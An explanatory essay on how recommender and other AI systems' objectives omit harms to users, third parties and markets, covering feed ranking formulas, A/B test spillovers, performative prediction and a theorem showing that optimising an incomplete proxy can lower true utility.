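# Building a deployed AI system's external effects into its objective

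## What a ranking system optimises and whom that leaves out

Engineers build most commercial machine-learning systems to maximise some measurable quantity, called the system's *objective*. A social media feed first shows the posts that a person will probably click on or reply to, and a route planner picks the fastest road. Both also have effects that their objectives leave out. Drivers on the fastest road may fill a quiet street with traffic, and a post that draws many clicks may mislead its readers or harm someone who never saw it. Researchers in machine learning, economics and law have proposed ways to include such effects in the objective or to make the company behind the system pay for them. Any such proposal has to start from what the objective already contains, and the feed is a good example because one large platform has published the formula for its feed.

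### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is a kind of recommender system. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, news sites, streaming services and online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually needs no query, so the list is already there when the user opens the app.

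The earliest recommenders relied on users' ratings. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate a post with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix similarly used star ratings. But according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, most people would not take the trouble to rate things, so designers turned to what people were already doing, such as clicking on a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on a reader's click history. Feeds now combine many kinds of behaviour in one formula.

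Twitter published its version in 2023, the first major social media platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company, now called X, has since released a good deal more, and the documentation that X (2026) put out in May follows its "For You" feed from start to finish. When a user opens the feed, the software looks up what that user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, some from followed accounts and some from a search across everybody else's posts for ones that match the user's record. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. For each post that remains, a neural network estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of fifteen actions.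 They include liking the post, replying, reposting, clicking, watching the video and following the author, but also blocking, muting or reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The *ranking score* determines the order of the list. The software first makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the score of a second post by the same author. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and runs a final filter for spam, gore and deleted material.

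X published the weights themselves in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the August code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. By then the model was making about sixty predictions per post, and the system narrowed a few thousand candidate posts to the 35 it displayed.

Some invented probabilities show how the weights work. Suppose the model gives a joke a 10% chance of a like from this user, a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score from those three actions is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0234, or about 0.037. A provocative question has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and the same chance of a report. It scores 0.025 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.052, and ranks above the joke. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, so weights of 234 and 0.5 don't mean that one report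 cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, and a tiny probability needs a large weight to affect the score.

The *operator*, the person or company that builds, runs and controls the system, chooses these numbers, and X changes them often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code releases, Mick tracks the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December.

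All fifteen actions in the formula, as documented in May, are still actions of the viewer. If a post spreads a lie about a shopkeeper, the formula has no term for the shopkeeper's loss. That loss can affect the post's score indirectly, because some viewers report posts out of concern for other people and the model learns to predict those reports. The filters also help, but a filter mostly makes a yes-or-no decision about content that the operator has ruled out. If a post passes, the documented formula subtracts nothing for any harm the post still does.

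### Clicks as a stand-in for value

The simplest ranking score uses a single prediction, the chance of a click. An item's *click-through rate* is the share of its showings that lead to a click, so a post with 120 clicks in 1,000 showings has a rate of 12%. *Engagement* covers recorded user activity more broadly, including clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time. Both are *proxies*, measurable quantities that designers put in the objective in place of what people want.

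Early news recommenders equated value to the user with clicks on headlines. Clickbait, in Partnership on AI's phrase, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) counts it among the earliest recognised examples of recommender misalignment. Ranking by the chance of a click rewarded attention-grabbing titles whatever the articles contained. Yahoo and Facebook responded by also using dwell time, which is how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the list, and misleading titles do less well on that measure. But dwell time is also an imperfect proxy, and the same paper warns that switching from clicks to time spent in the app could reduce clickbait and increase addiction.

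Engagement is still a reasonable thing to measure. Nobody uses a system that produces none, and Partnership on AI notes that this holds whether the money comes from advertising, subscriptions or philanthropy. Public-interest news organisations such as the BBC also rank by engagement. A burst of comments sometimes means that the feed is showing people something important.

Most work on better proxies tries to close the gap between what readers click on and what they value. Even if that work succeeded completely, the objective would still include only the reader's interests.

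### Harm to users, harm to others and changes in prices

An *external effect* is a gain or loss that a system causes but its objective does not count. It can fall on users, other people or markets. Economists use the term *externality* more narrowly. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), which applies welfare economics to AI, says that an externality exists whenever an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits.

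The difference between an external effect and an externality matters most for users. If the score includes minutes watched but has no term for regret, someone who loses an evening to a feed and regrets it has suffered an external effect. Whether they have suffered an externality is arguable, since they opened the app and kept scrolling. Korinek and Balwit count it as an externality when a system manipulates consumers into buying goods on false pretexts, which seems right because agreement obtained by deceit is hardly agreement. Ordinary wasted time is harder to classify.

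There is no such doubt about third parties, because they never agreed to anything. People under automated surveillance are one example. Stray and colleagues (2021) give two more: residents of a calm neighbourhood when an app directs drivers through it, and people affected by product recommendations that damage the environment. Korinek and Balwit add a platform that promises its users social contact and, in providing it, creates echo chambers and weakens democratic processes. Its users are also members of the public it harms, so someone who benefits from reading the feed can still be harmed by it as a citizen.

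Other effects reach people through prices. If AI systems displace workers and create too few new jobs, demand for labour falls and so do wages, even for people who have never dealt with such a system. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*. It needs separate treatment because employers save what workers lose in wages, so much of the loss cancels out in total, even though the workers are poorer. How much weight an objective should give to such an effect therefore depends on how much one cares who gains and who loses. A social welfare function expresses that judgement as a rule for combining everyone's gains and losses into one number.

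External effects can also be good. A tool that helps scientists make discoveries may benefit the public far more than it benefits its developer, and an objective that includes only the developer's revenue will undervalue it. Korinek and Balwit therefore want the decision to include both harms and benefits to others, but they do not ask for external effects to be zero. In their view, many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to run at all, but a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having.

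*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar problem in machine learning. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but there may be a great many other things the robot could damage. The paper therefore considers a general penalty for changing the environment. It also notes that avoiding side effects is a proxy for the real aim of preventing negative externalities, since the robot has no reason to avoid a side effect that everybody welcomes.

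*Proxy* has the same meaning here as it did for clicks. An engineer can try to measure how much a room has changed without knowing what anybody in it wants, whereas harm to people's interests is much harder to measure. But a penalty on change discourages welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the existing state of things may already reflect human preferences. That is a fair assumption about an office, but it is much less clear what undisturbed state of public debate a feed should preserve.

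### Direct and social alignment

An operator may leave people out of a system's objective by mistake or on purpose. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever this does to others, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

They explain the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the program picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and produces biased hiring decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation, and he does not change course. This is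 a failure of social alignment: the model achieved the goal that Mark assigned to it, and society bore the cost. (The polarisation is part of the story. Korinek and Balwit are not measuring what real feeds do.)

Later in the paper, Mark appears again with the same model and the same polarisation, but this time he is dismayed to learn of it. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the goal Mark gave the system was too narrow to cover things he himself cares about. An auditor with full access to the code and to every effect on users could not tell which kind of failure it was without knowing what Mark wanted.

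This distinction affects what would help. The dismayed Mark has a design problem, and he will probably use a better objective if somebody gives him one. The indifferent Mark could ignore the same objective. For cases like his, Korinek and Balwit look to governance, meaning social norms, laws and markets that give an operator reasons to change course.

The two failures can also occur together. Ted's rejected applicants suffer an externality, since the paper counts unfair discrimination against job applicants as one. Direct alignment protects other people only as far as the operator is altruistic, so if the screener had worked as Ted hoped, the applicants would have escaped harm because he happened to care about racial bias.

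### Three posts

In an invented example, a feed has one top slot and three posts to choose from. Each post has a probability *p* that a reader who sees it will click, a value *v* to the reader per click, and a harm *e* to other people per click. Both *v* and *e* can be measured in cents, with *v* as the amount a reader would pay for the post and *e* as the amount others would pay to be spared its effects. Post A is a thin rumour about a neighbour under a teasing headline. Post B is a good recipe. Post C describes a shortcut through a residential street, which saves drivers time but harms residents nearly as much through noise and danger. In 1,000 showings, a post gets 1,000*p* clicks, is worth 1,000*pv* to its readers, and has a net value of 1,000*p*(*v* − *e*) after subtracting the harm to others.

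| Post | *p* | *v* | *e* | Clicks | Value to readers | Cost to others | Value minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (rumour) | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 120 | 24 | 60 | −36 |
| B (recipe) | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| C (shortcut) | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Suppose a feed can show a reader a rumour, a shortcut or a recipe. Ranking by clicks puts the rumour first. Ranking by value to the reader puts the shortcut first, even though it harms other people. If the ranking also subtracts that harm, the recipe comes first.

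A successful cure for clickbait would replace A with C. Readers would get about four times as much out of the slot, 100 instead of 24, but the harm to everybody else would rise from 60 to 90. The cure is still worth having because the total rises from −36 to 10, though that is 70 less than the recipe would have delivered. Asking readers would not close the gap either. Facebook surveys users on whether particular posts are "worth your time". A question like that would expose the rumour, but the shortcut would get the highest rating because the people who answer are the drivers. Stray and colleagues make the general point in their 2022 paper that society may suffer if designers attend only to the well-being of individuals.

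The recipe wins because its net value is higher, not because it is harmless. If the shortcut cost others 0.1 per click instead of 0.9, it would score 90 against the recipe's 80 and deserve the slot, even after counting the cost to residents. The two would tie at a cost of 0.2. This comparison assumes that a cent lost by a resident counts the same as a cent gained by a driver, which somebody has to decide. It also assumes that the operator knows all three numbers, while a model that predicts clicks provides only *p*.

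## Why external effects are missing from learning objectives

An operator who knew *p*, *v* and *e* for the rumour, the recipe and the shortcut could have the feed show the recipe. In practice, operators know *p* well, *v* roughly and *e* hardly at all, partly because of what their software records. Even a careful test can estimate *e* as zero when it is large, and an operator with a good estimate may still prefer not to use it.

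### What the logs record

When someone taps on the rumour, the app logs the user, the post, the time and the click. This log entry is already a complete training example, because it pairs a situation with the outcome the model should have predicted. A large platform collects enormous numbers of these examples every day at almost no cost.

The neighbour's loss leaves no such line. Suppose she runs a café and its revenue falls over the next three months. She may have no account on the platform. Bad weather could also explain the drop, and if the rumour caused it, 120 readers each contributed a little. In the three-post example, a click on the rumour did half a cent of harm, which nobody could have observed at the time. To train a model that predicts *e*, someone would have to work out such a figure for many posts.

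*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) argues that engagement is easy to measure and optimise but covers too short a time and too few people. Covering more people is harder than covering a longer time. An operator still has a user's account after six months and can ask whether the feed did them any good, but it has no account for someone who suffers because other people believed a false story.

Harm is easy to count in a simulation. Tests on live platforms are costly and risky, so Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, built a toy society whose members play a game, either cooperating with their neighbours or cheating them. Anyone with a cheating neighbour can try to swap them for someone else, whom a recommender suggests. The number of swaps represents engagement, and the share of cooperators represents the good of society. Among the simple rules that Carvalho tried,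 always suggesting a cheater produced the most swaps, because people kept needing another neighbour. An operator who saw only the engagement log would have rated that rule the best. When Carvalho trained recommenders to maximise engagement, they usually left the society worse off than recommenders trained to promote cooperation.

### Models that change their own data

In ordinary supervised learning, engineers choose the model with the smallest average error on a set of examples and assume that future examples will come from the same source. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study cases where the model itself breaks this assumption. Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions *performative*.

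In their notation, θ stands for the model's settings and Z for one example, such as an applicant's details together with whether they defaulted. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for predicting that example badly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a fixed source of data, D. If the model affects the data, the source becomes D(θ), and the quantity to minimise is the *performative risk*:

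PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over examples Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ affects both the predictions and the data. The operator usually doesn't know how it affects the data, so engineers treat changes in the data as drift. They retrain on recent data, deploy the new model and later retrain again. If this process settles, it ends at a *performatively stable* model, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes such a model as one that those data can never refute. It may differ from a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest performative risk.

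A biased coin shows the difference. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when nobody makes a forecast, and the true chance of heads rises by 2 points for every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A model trained on old tosses forecasts 70%, but once it is in use, heads comes up 74% of the time. The retrained model forecasts 74%, which moves the true chance to 74.8%, and the process settles at the stable forecast of 75%, which equals the true chance it produces. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, which has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, although heads then comes up only 76.7% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. In general, if μ is the amount by which the chance of heads exceeds one half without a forecast, and ε is the strength of the feedback, the original, stable and optimal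 forecasts exceed one half by μ, μ/(1 − ε) and μ/(1 − 2ε).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to settle.

None of this puts the borrower's interests into the objective. A stable credit model correctly predicts the defaults that its own ratings helped to cause, so the bank sees nothing to fix. The borrower's loss from the higher interest rate is not a prediction error, so the objective leaves it out. Minimising performative risk may not help either, because it can favour ratings that push people towards whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

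A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how an operator can go wrong by treating its model as fixed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign against late-night use, in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m. the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos to predict that they would like them. The campaign supplied the missing viewing data, but no data on lost sleep, and the recommender then offered more celebrity videos. New habits might explain part of the lasting effect, but the platform's logs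 also record a change in the mix of videos it recommended.

### How an A/B test hides shared harm

Before an operator changes its ranking formula, it usually runs an *A/B test*. A random group of users gets the new version, a control group keeps the old one, and analysts compare the averages. Suppose the new version makes public discussion nastier for everyone in both groups, and this lowers each person's score on a wellbeing scale by 2 points. Both averages fall from 70 to 68, so the measured effect is 68 − 68 = 0.

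If the new version also entertains the people who have it, the test result can even have the wrong sign. Say they gain 1 point from the entertainment. They end up at 69 and the control group at 68, so the test shows a gain of 1. After the launch everybody is at 69, a point lower than before the test.

Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, worked out how large such errors become on simulated social networks of up to a billion users, where people post more when their friends do. Let L be the effect of launching a change to everyone, and d the direct effect on a user who is the only one to get it. If a share *p* of users has the new version, then on average:

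- a control user gains *p*(L − d) from the treated people around them;
- a treated user gains *p*(L − d) + d.

The difference is d, whatever the value of *p*, so treating more users does not help. A longer test does not help much either, because the difference between the groups settles early, while the launch effect is still building up as influence passes from friend to friend. On networks where people have similar numbers of friends, the test measured about half of the launch effect when peer influence was of medium strength, and about a tenth when it was near the point where posting would grow without limit. Trencséni modelled extra posting rather than harm, but the same subtraction applies to a loss.

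What people choose for themselves can differ greatly from what they would choose for everyone. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok, with real money at stake. The average user wanted $55 to give it up if everyone else kept using it, but would pay $24 to have the whole campus give it up together. The latter figure rose to $43 with non-users included. For Instagram, the corresponding amounts were $47, $6 and $9. If researchers had switched off only single accounts, they would have found only the $55 and concluded that TikTok was good for its users. The students' answers to a direct question were less stark. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. College students are unusually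 heavy users, so the dollar amounts may not apply to other people.

The usual remedy is to randomise groups instead of individuals. Analysts divide the network into clusters of people who mostly deal with one another and give the new version to whole clusters, so that most of a treated user's friends get it too. Meta and LinkedIn have used such designs, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). A company can also randomise by region, or switch everyone back and forth between versions.

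Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, tested changes meant to increase video sharing on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. They ran an individual test and a clustered test side by side, with about 370 million users sorted into 73,340 clusters. Sharing rose by 7.8% in the individual test and by 26.6% in the clustered one. In the individual test, half of the shares that treated users sent to people in either group went to control users, who then shared more themselves, which narrowed the difference between the groups. In the clustered test, only a tenth of those shares went to control users. Even 26.6% probably understates the effect, because the tenth doesn't count shares to people outside the test, and more than half of all sharing on the platform crossed cluster boundaries.

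Clustering makes a test less precise because it leaves far fewer independent units to compare. After four weeks of a test on Kuaishou, a plain comparison of the clustered groups gave an interval of −0.32% to +0.66% for the effect on user retention. The interval narrowly excluded zero only after Min and colleagues adjusted for users' earlier behaviour. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) describes the choice of cluster size as a trade-off between bias and variance.

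Kuaishou's analysts were looking for increases in sharing, messaging and retention, which a company wants. The method also works for harms, if someone measures them. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) grouped users into clusters using records of who had mentioned each other. It varied the treatment both within and between clusters to separate the effect on people who received a message from the effect on those around them.

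Spillovers can occur without any contact between users. If the behaviour of both groups in an experiment feeds the same training data, each group affects what the other sees, a problem that *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines. It describes an experiment that randomised by country to keep friends from influencing each other across groups, but there are few countries to randomise. When an effect reaches everybody, there is no unaffected group for comparison. Neither group includes non-users or many of the people whom a system ranks. Companies often judge a recruiting tool by what it does for recruiters, as *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) points out, and the effects on jobseekers who get less exposure are hard to measure.

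### Who pays for restraint

Suppose the operator has good data and a sound test, and knows exactly how much the rumour harms the neighbour. If advertisers pay 1 cent per click, the rumour earns 120 cents in 1,000 showings and the recipe earns 80, so switching to the recipe costs the operator 40 cents. The switch gives readers a benefit worth 56 cents and spares other people 60 cents of harm, but neither amount affects the operator's earnings unless there is something like a tax or a liability rule.

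Experiments suggest that restraint costs platforms money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), 742 people agreed to install the extension. Users who saw less toxic material spent less time on the three platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts were also less toxic, which benefits other people but earns the platform nothing.

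Kalra (2025) found a similar conflict in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video app. Replacing the personalised feed with random posts reduced exposure to toxic content by 27% and total use by 35%. The 35% overstates how much use would fall if only toxic posts were removed, because a random feed also loses the other benefits of personalisation.

Competition makes restraint more expensive. In the browser experiment, users moved some of their time to platforms where the extension did not work, so a company that cleans up its feed alone may lose viewers and advertising to a rival. If every platform had to do the same, users would have fewer places to go and each company would probably lose less. Unhappy users also cannot be counted on to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they kept using a platform that they wished their campus could switch off. Fear of missing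 out was the main reason for 40% of those using TikTok and 76% of those using Instagram.

Self-interest does correct some mistakes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites evidence that chasing clicks can reduce people's use of a social network in the long run, which Facebook has acknowledged. A company that notices this will change its formula without outside pressure. But this correction depends on users using the network less, and the café owner in the rumour may never have been a user.

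### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Even a well-meaning operator cannot list everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this problem to one that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. To control a worker's conduct entirely by contract, an employer would need a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every situation. In practice, nobody can write one. The first two columns of the table below follow their comparison, and the third applies it to a feed.

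| Why contracts have gaps | Why objectives have gaps | In a feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parties cannot think of every situation | The designer cannot either | Nobody foresees that a popular shortcut will fill a quiet street |
| Drafting more terms costs time and money | So does engineering them | A team leaves out an effect that seems too small to model |
| A court could not verify some facts | No known method can learn some quantities | The quality of public debate |
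| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the objective | The operator launches first and adjusts the weights later |

Some gaps are therefore deliberate and even sensible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and that designers should plan for them as a good contract lawyer would.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined, which earns a reward for moving boxes and knocks over a vase. Suppose the owner instead hires a person, with a contract that pays per box and does not mention vases. The person walks around the vase, because human contracts come with implied terms, which courts, reputation and guilt enforce, and both sides know this when they sign. The robot has only the written terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing society's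 norms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want systems that can consult those norms when the written objective leaves a gap. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of one another, so they start with far more of this background than the robot did. But *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) finds that, even for language models, no developer can specify in advance what a model should do in every scenario.

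In the economics of contracts, paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them according to test scores, even though it ignores a usable measurement. Teachers paid by test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. By the same logic, an operator that cannot measure harm to others may do more good by reducing the weight on clicks than by predicting clicks more accurately. The damage from leaving such harm out of the objective depends on how hard the system optimises, and there is a theorem about this relationship.

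The comparison is limited because a contract has two parties and an externality affects a third. A complete contract for moving boxes could still require the worker to dump them in somebody else's garden. It would achieve direct alignment, since the worker would be fully aligned with the employer, but it would ignore the garden owner's interests. Accounting for everyone else also requires deciding how much each person's interests count, and people disagree about that.

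### What better engineering could remove

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, classify the bad practices that lead to external effects, using categories from the sociologist Robert Merton. They give one example of each:

- **Ignorance.** A company assigns staff to time slots at the water cooler to save time, and doesn't realise that the conversations there matter to them.
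- **Error.** A hiring program learns from past decisions on the false assumption that those decisions were fair.
- **Immediacy of interests.** A firm maximises this quarter's sales through aggressive discounts and ignores what they do later to customers and competitors.

Each example comes with a fix. For the water cooler, the objective gets a term for every pair of employees, with a benefit if they share a slot and a penalty if they don't. The hiring program must keep every group's hiring rate at or above 80% of the highest group's. For the discounts, the firm maximises sales + λW, where λ is a weight and W is the total gains to the company and its customers minus the harm to others.

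Engineers can do most about effects that are missing because of ignorance or error, though they can't eliminate these gaps. They can stop assuming that a model leaves its data unchanged, and keep measuring after a campaign ends, as Luo and colleagues did. They can also use clusters to find spillovers that stay fairly local, and survey users months later. This is still a lot of work. With 100 employees, the repaired water-cooler objective needs figures for 4,950 pairs. Those figures also measure what a conversation is worth to the company, so the employees' own enjoyment counts only as far as it raises productivity. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover faults in data collection, and that nobody can be sure of having found all the people affected.

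The incentive problem does not fit the scheme well. "Immediacy of interests" describes a firm that harms its own future, and a longer planning horizon would help such a firm. An operator that harms outsiders may not be making a mistake, and the arrangement can stay profitable as long as the outsiders cannot make the operator pay for the harm. The formula sales + λW would account for their losses, but the company chooses λ and can set it to zero.

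## What strong optimisation does to effects the objective omits

When a company gives other people's losses a weight of zero, its system is not penalised for harming them, even if the company means no harm. The severity of the harm depends on how strongly the system optimises and whether harming people raises its score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation mathematically and proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually does more harm than good. Other researchers have since disputed those conditions and proposed different ones.

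### The model

In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and prefers more of each. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute. *True utility*, U, measures how good a state is for the person. Resources are limited, so the model rules out states where a cost function, which rises with every attribute, is too high. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

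The person can change the world only through a machine. Nobody can list everything they care about, so the person gives the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the world's attributes. This proxy is the machine's only link to what the person wants. The machine moves the world from one feasible state to the next until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy.

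Suppose, for example, that the floors are zero and the feed starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the machine raises revenue and quality together, the total climbs to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as revenue and quality reach 7.07 each and diversity and well-being reach zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculation, utility also ended below its starting level, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

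### Two attributes and a budget of 10

An even smaller example shows what determines the size of the loss. Attributes *x* and *y* share a budget of 10. Each starts at 2 and cannot go below zero. The proxy is *x* alone. Suppose the machine spends the 6 spare units on *x* before it takes anything from *y*. The table compares two possible forms of true utility.

| *x* | *y* | U = √*x* + √*y* | U = ln *x* + ln *y* |
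| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

Utility rises while the spare resources last and falls once the machine starts reducing *y*. With square roots, utility falls only to 3.16, which is still above its starting level. With logarithms, it drops below its starting level when *y* is down to about 0.42, and it keeps falling. Moving from *x* = 9.9 to *x* = 9.99 then barely improves the proxy but lowers the person's utility by 2.29.

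If true utility were *x* + *y*, reducing *y* would not lower it, because each unit taken from *y* is added to *x*. The loss therefore depends on how much the omitted attribute matters when little of it is left. A logarithmic term suits something people cannot do without, like drinking water.

### Why the omitted attributes run out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute *y* were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the proxy by reducing *y* slightly and using the freed resources to increase *x*, so it would not have settled yet.

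This need not be bad, as the case of *x* + *y* shows, so their main theorem adds a condition. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that are within the resource limits and have utility of at least *u* must be *compact* for every *u*, however low. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to states that exceed the resource limits or have utility below *u*. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given *u* or lower, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

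The proof uses the fact that a compact collection of states contains one with the highest proxy score. Even from that state, the machine can raise the proxy score further by reducing an omitted attribute slightly more. Its score is then higher than that of any state in the collection, so it must have left the collection, and every feasible state outside has utility below *u*.

Diminishing returns make the condition likely to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource when slightly more is allocated to it. With square roots, at *x* = 8 and *y* = 2, the sensitivity of *x* is about 0.18 and that of *y* about 0.35. Moving resources from *y* to *x* already lowers the person's utility at this point, but it still raises the proxy.

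### Freezing the rest or revising the proxy

One remedy is to stop the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. If *y* stays at 2, the machine stops at *x* = 8, with a utility of 4.24 under square roots. The best possible state is 5 of each, with a utility of 4.47, so freezing *y* loses only 0.23. When the omitted attributes are fixed, every gain in the proxy is a real gain, provided the proxy then ranks states as the person would. But a real machine would have to leave alone a huge number of things that nobody has listed. Impact penalties, which deduct reward for changing the world more than a task requires, are meant to approximate this restriction.

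The other remedy is to let the person check the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the machine off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a machine could destroy a great deal of *y* for a tiny gain in *x* before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy. If the person always puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, small enough steps between checks guarantee an improvement.

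In the two-attribute example, *y* is the more sensitive attribute at *x* = 8 and *y* = 2, so the person makes *y* the new proxy. If the machine moves one unit between checks, it reaches 5 of each after three checks. The sensitivities are then equal, and the person switches it off at the best possible state. If it moves six units between checks, it jumps to *x* = 2 and *y* = 8, then back, and never improves. The method works only if the machine changes the world little between checks.

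With more attributes, revising the proxy alone may not reach the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the remedies does reach it. In each period, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine leaves all the others unchanged. This guarantee requires utility to have non-increasing returns and costs to meet a corresponding condition. In practice, the person would have to know how sensitive every attribute is and be able to freeze those left out of the proxy.

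### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum values, but argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that utility will fall below its starting level unless the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In an example of Neth's with two attributes and a floor of zero, the machine reduces one of them to zero, yet utility still rises from 4 to about 4.25.

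This condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. If nothing can be worse than −100, then every state that resources allow is at least that good, and the set of these states is unbounded once the floors are ignored. Yet optimising a proxy can do harm even when utility has a lowest value.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best affordable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
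- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every affordable state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present.

Minimal Balance implies that the machine misses the best state, while Actual Balance implies that it eventually leaves the person worse off than if they had never switched it on. The square-root example satisfies Minimal Balance, since the best state has 5 of each. It does not satisfy Actual Balance from a start of 2 each, because stripping *y* raises utility from 2.83 to 3.16. Actual Balance does hold from a start of 3 each, because utility then falls from 3.46 to 3.16. The dividing line is a start of 2.5 each.

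Neth measures the two kinds of loss separately. Starting from 2 each, the *ideal proxy loss* is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31, and the *actual proxy loss* is 2.83 − 3.16 = −0.33, which is a gain. People who argue about whether a feed is harmful may be using different baselines, since a feed can be much worse than the best possible feed and still be better than none.

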